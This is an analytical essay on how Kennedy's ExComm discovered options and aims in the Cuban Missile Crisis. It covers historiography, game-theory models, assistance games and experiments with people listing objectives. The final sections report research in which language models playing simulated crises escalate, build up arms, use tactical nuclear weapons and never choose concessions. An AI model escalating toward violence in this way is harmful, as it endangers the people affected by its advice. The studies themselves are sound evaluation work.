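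The remark is good evidence that Kennedy feared impeachment, but weak evidence that this fear led him to choose a blockade. His party controlled both houses of Congress, so impeachment was unlikely. He also made the remark after announcing the blockade, when both brothers had reason to reassure each other that they had been forced into it.

Although Kennedy thought the missiles made little military difference, he never seriously considered leaving them alone. Domestic politics helps explain that, but not why he preferred a blockade to a strike. McNamara listed serious political trouble at home among the blockade's disadvantages, and congressional leaders told Kennedy it was too weak, so he would have had good reason to bomb if he had mainly wanted to please voters.

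Fear of the voters also does little to explain why Kennedy gave up the Jupiters, though it explains well why he hid the trade. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that a written record could ruin his own political career. Glaeser adds that the Kennedys let an article be published that attacked Stevenson for proposing a missile trade, although the President had just made one. The President had seen the article before publication and then told Stevenson that he had not.

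Glaeser argues that Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had not backed down. Troops were already moving to the southeastern United States so that bombing could begin around 29 October and landings about a week later. Most of Kennedy's advisers supported an attack if the blockade failed. Those who might have backed further negotiation, such as Stevenson, Ball, Schlesinger and perhaps Thompson, would have found it hard to join forces, partly because both Kennedy brothers disliked Stevenson. Glaeser allows that Kennedy might have delayed an invasion to keep negotiating.

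How likely an invasion was depends on what Khrushchev refused. If he had insisted on a public trade, an invasion seems less likely than Glaeser thinks. Kennedy had prepared a way to accept such a trade through the United Nations, and by Saturday evening Johnson, Ball and McCone had all spoken in favour of trading. Glaeser underestimates this support because he looks for it mainly among Stevenson's friends.

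If Khrushchev had refused to remove the missiles on any terms, the support for a trade would have been no use. Kennedy could have tightened the blockade, as he said he preferred, but the Chiefs wanted to attack by Monday 29 October, and the Cubans and Soviets had begun to shoot at American planes. In that case Glaeser's estimate is plausible, though nobody can put a reliable figure on it. Kennedy had so far rejected or postponed every attack his advisers had proposed, but he had never had to do so after the blockade had clearly failed.

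### Three readings of the same remarks

A defender of any of these views can find a way to explain almost any remark in the record. The table shows this for one remark and two decisions.

| Event | Aims discovered | Aims held throughout | Aims rationalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October: Robert Kennedy asks what kind of country the United States is | The proposal for a surprise attack made him see that he cared about this | He had always cared and the proposal reminded him | He disliked the strike for other reasons and chose a respectable one |
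| 21 October: Kennedy insists on removal in his speech | Hearing a mere standstill proposed, he saw that he could not accept it | He had wanted removal since the first morning | He needed a strong demand to make a weak measure look firm |
| 27 October: Bundy accepts the secret assurance | He found that he minded the appearance of a trade more than the trade | He wanted to protect the alliance all along, and secrecy did so | He had to support the President and told himself that it was not a deal |

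The second reading of the speech is the most convincing. Kennedy had talked about removing the missiles all week, and the others had neglected that aim while they worked on the blockade. Robert Kennedy's remark seems unlikely to have been a rationalisation, because he had not yet decided against a strike and was still tempted by one the next day.

It is harder to say whether Robert Kennedy discovered the aim or already had it. From the same few minutes of tape, Gibson could call his concern a consequence that came up in conversation, and Anderson could call it an aim that came out of an objection. They differ in what they count as an aim. Gibson means the removal of the missiles, which stayed fairly constant, while Anderson includes the conditions that an acceptable way of removing them had to meet, many of which appeared during the week. Even if Kennedy had privately held the belief for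 years, nobody who asked the group for its aims on Tuesday would have heard it.

Bundy's case is the least certain. His admission in his memoir about betraying an ally suggests that some of his objection remained. But he wrote the memoir more than twenty years later, and no Oval Office recording shows what he said when Rusk made the proposal.

### Was it a good way to decide?

Kennedy formed the ExComm partly to avoid repeating the mistakes of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by exiles in April 1961. He wanted less deference to experts and to his own opinion. The psychologist Irving Janis thought he had succeeded. Janis popularized the term "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups agree too soon, and he used the ExComm as an example of a group that avoided it.

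In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) tested whether presidents who decide more carefully get better results. They examined nineteen crises since the Second World War for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, including failing to survey aims or alternatives, overlooking the risks of the preferred choice and not reconsidering options rejected earlier. They rated the handling of the missile crisis highly.

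Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, replied that Herek and colleagues had relied on incomplete sources. Welch, who had introduced the transcripts of 27 October with Blight, knew the newer evidence well. He argued that it cast doubt on their conclusions and on their criteria for judging decisions. Herek and colleagues answered him in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

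The evidence since then supports Welch on the rating. The advisers paid little attention to why Khrushchev had acted, asked few of the allies what they thought of a trade, and spent far longer testing the blockade plan than the air strike plan. But they returned to options they had rejected, and on 19 October the two teams looked hard for faults in each other's plans. On those points the group deserves much of the credit that Herek and colleagues gave it.

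The criterion about aims is the most troublesome. A group is rated poorly if it fails to survey its aims, which assumes that it could have listed them near the start. If Anderson is right, some aims came up only when people examined an option and objected to it. Tuesday's discussion was poor by this criterion because nobody asked whether a surprise attack was something the United States should do. By Thursday the group had raised that question by continuing to discuss the strike. A fair rating would have to judge whether the group kept looking for aims, as well as how complete its first list was.

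Gibson questions whether careful procedure always helps. He thinks the open discussion that Janis praised produced "grouptalk", his term for conversation in which people converge on one story and keep its weaknesses from becoming an effective objection. He also thinks this turned out well, because the advisers had no safe option and might have been unable to choose if they had fully discussed every danger. This is possible, but one fortunate outcome is weak evidence for it. The ExComm might have examined the dangers of the blockade more thoroughly and still chosen it, because the air strike was at least as dangerous.

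Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, so their findings don't depend on the argument over the Cuban crisis. They asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results. The group's structure and the way it handled information were both significantly related to how well a decision served the national interest and how much international conflict followed. The situation the group faced made very little difference. This supports the general idea that Herek and colleagues had tested. But Schafer and Crichlow relied on case studies to judge how each group had worked. The people who write case studies usually know how the decision turned out, so they may have looked harder for mistakes where things went badly.

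## Formal models of choosing when options and aims both change

Scholars of the ExComm disagreed partly because they meant different things by an aim. Anyone who builds a formal model has to settle this in advance by specifying what can vary and what stays fixed. Since the 1960s, game theorists have modelled the missile crisis as a contest between two governments. More recently, computer scientists have modelled a machine that has to infer the aims of the person it helps. The two kinds of model keep different things fixed, so they can represent different parts of what happened in October 1962.

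### The crisis as a game

In game theory, a game has players, a list of choices for each player, and each player's ranking of the possible outcomes. The theorist assumes that the players are rational and looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zagare (2014) reviewed the main attempts to explain the crisis this way, including his own, and judged the others incomplete.

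Many formal models of the crisis use Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other, each wanting the other to swerve and neither wanting to crash. In Nigel Howard's model, the United States chooses between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses between withdrawing the missiles and keeping them. The table shows the rankings he assumed, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, with the American figure first.

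| | Soviet Union withdraws | Soviet Union keeps the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| United States blockades | Compromise: 3, 3 | Soviet victory: 2, 4 |
| United States strikes | American victory: 4, 2 | War: 1, 1 |

The only stable outcomes are the two victories. Either side could gain by abandoning the compromise, the Americans by striking and the Soviets by keeping the missiles, so the game does not easily explain a crisis that ended in a compromise. Howard let each side choose a rule for responding to what it expected of the other. The compromise becomes stable if the Soviet Union will withdraw only when it expects no strike, and the United States will hold back only when it expects the Soviet Union to follow that rule. John Harsanyi, another game theorist, objected that the United States had a different rule that never did worse and sometimes did better. He argued that a rational government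 would have used that rule, and that the Soviets, expecting this, would have kept their missiles.

Thomas Schelling's better-known account describes the crisis as a "competition in risk-taking", which Kennedy won by showing that he would let events slip out of control. Zagare notes that in Robert Powell's formal version, such a contest can end only in victory for one side or in disaster, whereas the real crisis ended in a bargain. The records also count against Schelling's account, because Kennedy neither intended nor knew of the danger created by the hunt for the Soviet submarine B-59, which was the kind of danger Schelling had in mind.

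All these models begin with a finished list of options. Howard's model starts on 16 October and already lists the blockade, although Kennedy's list that morning consisted of three sizes of attack. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel allowed more choices, including doing nothing, combining a blockade with a strike, and Soviet escalation, for a total of twelve possible outcomes. Their method traces a plausible path from the discovery of the missiles to the blockade and then the withdrawal. But they also list the blockade from the first day, and neither their model nor Howard's includes trading away the Jupiter missiles. Steven Brams starts on 22 October, when Kennedy announced the blockade, so his model cannot explain why Kennedy chose it.

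The models also treat each government as one player with one ranking of outcomes. On 20 October, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a strike, and the rest disagreed about what a blockade was for. A ranking that puts a successful strike above a compromise might describe LeMay, or Kennedy on the first morning of the crisis, but not Kennedy on 27 October.

Some theorists have let leaders' preferences, or their beliefs about each other's preferences, change during the crisis. In one of Brams's versions, Khrushchev's preferences "deteriorated" until he liked the compromise best. The Presidium notes do show his demands rising and then collapsing within three days, but Brams assumed the change without explaining it in his model. In Harrison Wagner's model, each leader is unsure of the other's preferences and learns about them from the other's actions. Zagare complains that Wagner inferred the leaders'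 preferences from their actions and then used those preferences to explain the same actions. Zagare's own model starts from general assumptions about what governments prefer and explains the settlement by what Khrushchev learned from the American response. In both Wagner's and Zagare's models, the leaders learn about each other but learn nothing new about what they themselves want.

*Interdependence in a Crisis Situation*, by the Soviet team of Sergeev, Akimov and colleagues, allows both sides' preferences to change. The team classed each of 34 Soviet and American actions between July 1962 and January 1963 as cooperation or conflict, and calculated which of 576 possible games made the sequence most likely. Up to 22 October, more than 160 games fitted equally well. Around 26 and 27 October, two similar games were the most likely, and by 7 January only Chicken was. But both games for 26 and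 27 October, the most dangerous days, assume American escalation, while on the tape of 27 October Kennedy argues for a trade. The method also cannot represent a new option, because it treats every action as either cooperation or conflict.

Game theorists have continued to refine their models of the contest between the two governments. For example, *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models it as a game of Chicken that both sides play over time. An explanation of why the two governments stopped short of war can reasonably start from the options they ended up using, but an adviser sitting with Kennedy on the first Tuesday did not yet have a list of those options.

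### Where options come from

Research on decision-making in general had the same gap. In 1979 Alexander observed in *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* that scholars had written at length about setting goals and evaluating alternatives, but usually gave only a sentence or two to how people come up with the alternatives. However well people evaluate their alternatives, they cannot choose one that nobody has thought of.

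Alexander thought people should design options while discussing their goals, so that each could influence the other. But he thought they should put off evaluating the options, so that they didn't reject any before developing them. He found qualified support for these ideas in three case studies, including one on American policy in Vietnam.

The ExComm's experience supports the first piece of advice better than the second. McNamara found the blockade by rethinking the aim, but Thompson improved the blockade plan only after Kennedy pointed out its main weakness. Early criticism helped here, which fits Anderson's finding that objections brought out the group's aims.

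### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which a machine starts out not knowing what its user wants. The user and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on numbers that describe the user's aims, such as how much one result matters compared with another. The user knows these numbers, but the machine has only a probability for each set of values they might have.

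At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The machine then uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, to raise the probability of aims that made the person's action likely and lower the probability of the others. Because the machine and the person share the same reward, the machine does better by learning what the person wants, and it may do better still by asking.

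In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to the person, and a staple is worth 1 minus that amount. If the person makes two staples, the robot might conclude that a paperclip is worth less than a third. It then acts as if the value were one sixth, the average of the remaining possibilities, and makes 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting on the average is the best policy once the robot has no more chances to learn.

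Someone whose number is 0.49 values the two items almost equally. Making two staples would be worth 0.02 more to this person than making one of each, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which teaches the robot to make 50 of each. An official who knew that a planner was learning from him would have a similar reason to speak partly to teach it, so his remarks might not directly show what he wanted.

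This definition assumes that the person's aims stay the same throughout, that the person knows them from the start, and that the machine's list includes them. It also assumes only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing aims to future work. Only Kennedy could make the final decision in October 1962, but a planner would have heard more than a dozen other people and had to judge what their remarks revealed about his aims.

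### Larger problems and changing aims

For years researchers could solve these games only when there were very few possible aims, usually under twenty. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the computer game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without knowing which house the player has in mind. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. With a standard training method, most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team then trained a network to predict the house and the player's next moves, and used the predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

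Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others. A huge number of possible aims is therefore no longer a barrier in itself. But each player could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint that did not change while they worked, whereas Kennedy had no complete, fixed picture of the settlement he wanted.

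In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's aims change from one round to the next. With their learning methods, the person and the machine eventually earn, on average, close to 63 per cent or more of what they would have earned by following the best fixed pair of rules, judged in hindsight. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a higher share, provided that most computer scientists are right about which problems are hard.

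The guarantee requires the whole sequence of aims to be fixed before play begins, so that neither player's actions can affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible if an opponent can choose each new aim after watching the earlier rounds. In their simplest case, the person has three possible aims but only two signals to send the machine, and the pair earn a point when the machine identifies the right aim. The opponent can make them lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they practise.

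Kennedy's case lies between these two, and neither the guarantee nor the proof of failure applies to it. What he was willing to accept changed partly because of what his advisers said, so nobody could have fixed the sequence beforehand. But he was not changing his aims to defeat his advisers.

### Removal first or peace first

In an invented example set in the first week, such a planner scores each option from 0 to 10 on removing the missiles, avoiding war and keeping the allies' trust. The planner treats two sets of weights as possible descriptions of Kennedy's priorities. If he puts removal first, the weights are 0.7 for removal, 0.2 for avoiding war and 0.1 for trust. If he puts peace first, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The planner multiplies each of an option's scores by its weight and adds the results to get the option's total.

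| Option | Removal | Avoiding war | Allied trust | Total if removal first | Total if peace first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Blockade | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Blockade with secret trade | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

At first the planner's list of options contains only the strike and the blockade, and it assigns a 70 per cent probability to removal first. The strike's expected total is 0.7 × 7.1 + 0.3 × 4.3, or 6.26. The blockade's is 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 6.4, or 5.84, so the planner recommends the strike.

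Kennedy then objects to a surprise attack. The planner assumes that he would do this with probability 0.3 if he put removal first and 0.9 if he put peace first. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for removal first and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for peace first. The new probability that he puts removal first is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.27), or about 44 per cent. The blockade now scores higher, by 6.05 to 5.53.

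The recommendation has changed although the planner has learned nothing new about Cuba or the Soviet Union. The planner switches to the blockade whenever the probability of removal first falls below about 58 per cent. It could also have calculated beforehand the value of discussing a surprise attack with Kennedy. There was a 48 per cent chance that he would object, in which case switching to the blockade would gain about 0.53, so hearing his reaction was worth about 0.25 on average.

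### The value of a missing option

After the objection, the planner could try to learn for certain which set of weights is Kennedy's. It would then choose the strike if he put removal first and the blockade if he put peace first. Its expected total would be 0.4375 × 7.1 + 0.5625 × 6.4 ≈ 6.71, about 0.66 more than if it chose the blockade without knowing.

If someone instead suggests the blockade with a secret trade, the expected total rises to 8.23, a gain of about 2.18. That is more than three times the gain from knowing Kennedy's priorities perfectly. Once the trade is an option, learning the weights adds nothing, because the trade is the best choice under both sets of weights. A planner that only asked Kennedy about his priorities would have missed most of the possible improvement.

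The planner might look for a new option and fail to find one. On these figures, a search is worth more than certainty about the weights only if it has at least a 30 per cent chance of finding an option as good as the trade. The planner cannot calculate this threshold in advance, because the figure of 2.18 comes from an option that nobody has thought of yet.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) shows one way to model such a guess. Its agent assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a value to learning something it could not have foreseen. It then weighs that value against what it expects from the possibilities it already knows. This gives the agent a reason to explore, but it has to supply that value itself and cannot calculate it from the options it knows.

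*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent that comes across situations it did not know existed, while its available actions stay the same. The discovery of the missiles was such a situation, but the model cannot represent the blockade or the secret trade because they were new actions.

The group spent much of its search in 1962 adjusting ideas it already had. Rusk's private assurance, for example, was a new form of a trade that Kennedy had been considering for more than a week. A planner that looked for variants of rejected options might therefore have had a fair chance of finding this form of the trade.

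### An aim missing from the list

If the trade became public and its score for allied trust dropped from 6 to 2, its total would fall by only 0.4, to 7.83, because trust has a weight of 0.1. The trade would still easily beat the blockade. But Kennedy made secrecy a condition, which on the planner's figures meant he was ready to give up a very good option for a small reason.

The model probably lacks an aim, such as Robert Kennedy's concern for his own political career, which had nothing to do with the allies. The planner may instead have given the allies' trust too little weight, but that weight would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.34 before a public trade did worse than the blockade. The model is not entirely wrong about publicity, since President Kennedy had prepared a way to accept a public trade through the United Nations, but it cannot explain why he wanted so badly to avoid one.

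Bayes' rule only divides probability among the aims on the list, so a missing aim gets none, however strong the evidence. Asking Kennedy directly might not have helped either. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), a study of rules for collecting people's preferences, assumes that people can report only the preferences they are aware of at the time. An honest answer on Tuesday morning could have left out secrecy, because there was not yet a trade to keep secret. How much people leave out when they list their aims is a question for experiments.

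*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of aims with a set that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A shopper might ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake is for twelve people, then rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model suggests new aims, drops those that no longer seem likely and ranks the rest.

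Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, with the possible answers standing in for aims. When the list included the right answer, their best method picked it every time. When a language model had to write the list itself, the same method was right only a third of the time, and simpler methods did about as well. Getting the right candidate onto the list was therefore much harder than recognising it there. They used small models for at least some of these tests, and stronger ones would probably write better lists. They don't claim that their method finds the best answer.

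A planner also needs some way to notice that its list is incomplete. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built such a check into a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model keeps suggesting goals the person might have, such as opening an oven, and the system compares the person's movements with those each goal would require. It helps only when one goal has a probability above 80 per cent. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the system returns full control, and the language model uses the mismatch in making its next suggestions. Of the 12 people who tried the arm, 11 preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without help. Participants took about as long to finish their tasks as when steering alone, but spent less of that time at the controls.

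Kennedy's insistence on secrecy is the sort of mismatch this system detects, because it is unlikely under either set of weights. A planner with the same rule would have stopped making recommendations and asked him why he objected to publicity. But the system gets continuous evidence from a joystick. Kennedy settled the question of secrecy in one short meeting in the Oval Office, and a planner that was not in the room would have had no evidence of the mismatch.

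### Where the invented scores mislead

The trade's scores of 8 and 9 assume that Khrushchev would accept, which nobody in Washington knew on 27 October. If we lower both scores by two points to allow for a refusal, the trade improves on the blockade by only about 0.38, less than the 0.66 gained from learning Kennedy's weights. The example therefore shows that a new option can be worth more than a better understanding of the person's aims, but whether it is depends on how good the option is.

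The planner also took the objection to a surprise attack as evidence that Kennedy put peace first. But Robert Kennedy objected on moral grounds, and someone who put removal first might be just as likely to do so. If so, the probability stays at 70 per cent and the planner still recommends the strike. With the original figures, it recommends the blockade partly because it misread the objection. That mistake would matter if someone then proposed a strike with a day's warning, as Kennedy did that morning, because a warning answers much of the moral objection but does little to prevent a war.

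Adding up scores also lets a gain on one aim make up for almost any loss on another. If Kennedy puts removal first, choosing the strike over the blockade loses 1.0 point for the greater danger of war and 0.3 for the loss of trust, but gains 2.8 on removal. Zagare, citing Sorensen, reports that Kennedy put the risk of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A score of 2 out of 10 does not show how likely the planner thinks a war is, or how bad it would be. Kennedy would have needed both figures, and he might have wanted to set a maximum acceptable risk of war, regardless of any gain on removal.

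## Experiments with people stating aims and language models in simulated crises

The planner in the invented example began with three aims already written down for it. A real planner would have to get its aims from the people it served, most simply by asking them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how many of their aims people can list.

### What people leave off their lists

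Their first participants were business students, who imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school. The students wrote down every aim they could think of that mattered to the choice. They then ticked the relevant aims on a master list of 28 and marked which of these matched aims they had already written down. The ticked aims without a match were ones the students cared about but had not thought of.

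The second study repeated this with executives on a weekend course. They ranked their top ten aims a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. The third study used students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think about their aims, got a reminder halfway through, and could consult anyone they liked. The table shows the average number of aims per person.

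| Decision | Participants | Relevant aims | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies people failed to list slightly more than half of their aims, and many of those they missed were important to them. In the second study 35 per cent had not written down the aim they later ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave the aims they had listed an average rating of 7.4, compared with 6.8 for those they had missed.

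Some of these aims may have been afterthoughts, because people tend to tick things on a long list. But the internship students gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an aim that nobody had mentioned, so they weren't approving everything. The true share of missed aims may also be higher, because the students were generous in counting matches. One counted a wish for multicultural colleagues as a match for meeting senior managers.

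Keeney had found much the same thing at Seagate, a disk-drive maker that was building a software company out of about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and staff, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 aims, of which the average executive had named 14. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because the executives approved the combined list as a group and some of its aims may have mattered to only a few of them. It is better evidence for pooling lists. Kennedy's advisers did something similar without planning to, when Ball, Thompson and Robert Kennedy each added a concern that the others had not raised on Tuesday.

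If students with a week to think miss half of what they care about, it is not surprising that Kennedy's group, on the day it saw the photographs, did not mention surprise attacks or a way out for Khrushchev. An AI planner that treated that Tuesday's list of aims as complete would have made a serious mistake.

The experiments don't show whether people already held the aims they had left off their own lists. Bond and colleagues assume that people who tick an aim held it all along and had overlooked it. Some may have formed it on reading the list, just as the couple looking for a house may have come to like the wood only when they saw it. The master lists contained no options, so the studies did not test whether looking at an option brings out an aim. Bond and colleagues suggest that it can, and recommend trying out an alternative where this is cheap, for instance by hiring someone temporarily.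 They have no direct evidence that people with fuller lists make better decisions.

An AI planner could easily have given Kennedy a master list of aims on the first morning. The list might well have included the moral objection to a surprise attack, but probably not the secrecy of a trade, because nobody had yet proposed one.

### Two replays of 1962

Language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, let researchers simulate the leaders as well as the options with little effort. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) used the missile crisis to test a way of making such a model's reasoning easier to inspect. The model supplied the contents of a game tree, a diagram of moves and countermoves, and an ordinary program did the final calculation.

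The model played each leader in turn and proposed one to three actions at each point, which produced a tree of possible crises up to four moves long. A separate evaluator, meant to be neutral, then scored the end of each branch for both sides. The program chose one path by backward induction. It started from the last moves, assumed that the leader moving there would take the branch that scored best for his own side, and worked back to the beginning.

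Jansen and Pehlke ran this 60 times. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each step as escalation, de-escalation, a signal or waiting, and give each path an overall label. It labelled 56 of the 60 paths (93 per cent) as de-escalation. Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the method reliably reproduces how the crisis ended.

The earlier steps matched the history much less often than the ending did. The comparison used a four-step history from Zagare's review: the blockade, a Soviet protest combined with private willingness to negotiate, an exchange of assurances, and withdrawal. In the 43 four-move runs, the last step always matched, but the first matched in 53 per cent of runs, the second in 44 per cent and the third in 35 per cent. In the 17 shorter runs, the second step matched in 29 per cent. Choosing among the four labels at random would give a match a quarter of the time.

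The peaceful endings are probably due largely to backward induction. If the evaluator scores nuclear war as terrible for both sides, as almost any evaluator would, the program will avoid it whenever one of the leaders has a better move. The program could also read the scores at the end of every branch before it chose the first move. Kennedy had to choose without knowing how any branch would end, and his advisers disagreed about the likely outcomes.

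Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, used the crisis as the main test of a system that designs social simulations automatically. Their first request to it was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis." A "screenwriter" model wrote a plan for the experiment, "director" models criticised it and chose the best version, and "actor" models played the United States and the Soviet Union over thirteen days.

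In their simulation, the probability of peace mostly rose over the thirteen days, and the crisis ended in a "peaceful resolution, but tense relations". They used two automatic measures to score how similar in meaning the actors' decisions were to the historical ones. One gave 53.5 out of 100, and the other, which used the model GPT-5 mini, gave 72.5.

The ending and the scores are weak evidence that the actors reasoned like the leaders or chose a blockade or a trade for the right reasons. If the simulation departs from the storyline, a director introduces a "correction event" to bring it back. The similarity scores also change little when events depart from history. In another run, Guo and colleagues made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, and American and Soviet forces fought a limited conflict around 23 and 24 October. The two scores fell by only three to six points, to 50.9 and 66.3.

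Guo and colleagues also say that their actors can change their final goals and priorities as the situation develops, an ability an AI planner would have needed in the missile crisis. In one comparison they removed this ability along with the actors' specialist knowledge, emotions and individual outlooks, and the similarity score fell from 72.5 to 42.1. Because they removed everything at once, the fall doesn't show how much the changing goals contributed. The score also measures the similarity of actions, so it doesn't show whether an actor changed a goal.

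### Can a model that has read the history be tested on it?

Any model trained on a large share of the internet has learned from many accounts of the missile crisis that Kennedy chose a blockade, that Khrushchev backed down and that the Jupiters were part of the bargain. When such a model proposes a blockade on the first day, it may be reasoning from the situation or repeating those accounts, and the proposal looks the same either way. Jansen and Pehlke report no test to distinguish the two.

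The knowledge could affect a replay in several ways. It could add options that Kennedy did not yet have, or lead the evaluator to score peaceful branches highly because the real crisis ended well. It could also give the model playing Khrushchev the limits that Khrushchev disclosed only to the Presidium and that Kennedy's advisers had to guess.

Some of what the models have read is also wrong. In the list of historical actions that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, Kennedy ignores Khrushchev's second letter on 27 October and answers only the first, which is the story of the Trollope ploy. The list includes a secret deal, but places it on the following day. An actor that argued for the trade on the 27th, as Kennedy did for hours on the tape, might have scored lower.

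Researchers can try to disguise the crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set a series of crisis games between two fictional nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta is a cunning party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. A reader of this history would immediately recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev, and a language model presumably would too.

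Payne answers the objection by noting that each model played both sides and kept the same style whichever leader it played. Different models given the same profiles also behaved very differently. He argues that models copying the Cold War would have managed escalation carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, which these models mostly did not do. This is convincing evidence that memory of 1962 did not decide the results, though it may have had some influence. The argument works only because the games ended so differently from the real crisis. If a model played a disguised Kennedy well, it might still be drawing on its memory of 1962.

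A better test would change the facts so that the historical answer was wrong. The missiles in Turkey might be modern and essential to Turkish defence, or the Soviet leader might be using talks to finish his bases. A model that still recommended a blockade and a private trade would probably be repeating what it learned from the historical record. Until someone runs such a test, we learn more from a model's failure on the real crisis than from its success, because it failed even though the answer was available to it.

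### Where the invented crises come from

Most researchers avoid the problem by using fictional crises. Many build on an experiment that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the experiment's design and results and reuses part of it.

Rivera and colleagues created eight countries, each with its own history and objectives, and had one language model play all eight for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Another model then described the results, and the next day started from that description. The researchers tested five models from three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times.

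All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. They tended to build up arms, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers, which is the usual way of making a model polite and cautious.

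Elbaum and Panter asked whether an ordinary user could reduce this escalation. They kept the neutral starting point and the 27 actions but used a single small model, Mistral-7B, chosen because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They scored each day's actions for escalation, giving a nuclear attack 60 points and peaceful steps as little as minus 2. They ran ten simulations for each change they made.

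| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800. When it was included, the total number of nuclear actions across the ten simulations fell from roughly six to none. Scores still rose over the fourteen days, but more slowly.

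Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their results show that a user can easily make this model more restrained. But the instruction that worked best also gave the model a new aim, and the experiment can't show what happened to the old ones. They acknowledge that they have no way to measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a simulated Kennedy who let the missiles stay and said nothing about them would have scored very well.

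The milder instruction, to pursue the objectives while avoiding unwanted reactions, is closer to what Kennedy asked of his advisers, and it achieved half as much. A planner's users would have to decide how much escalation to accept in pursuit of their other aims, and they may make that choice without noticing when they word an instruction.

### Twenty-one games without a concession

Payne's games let the models reason more before acting. He matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

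The models chose from a ladder of 30 options: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps upward from a diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one went as far as threatening the other side's cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

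No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that the models' training may have made giving way harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

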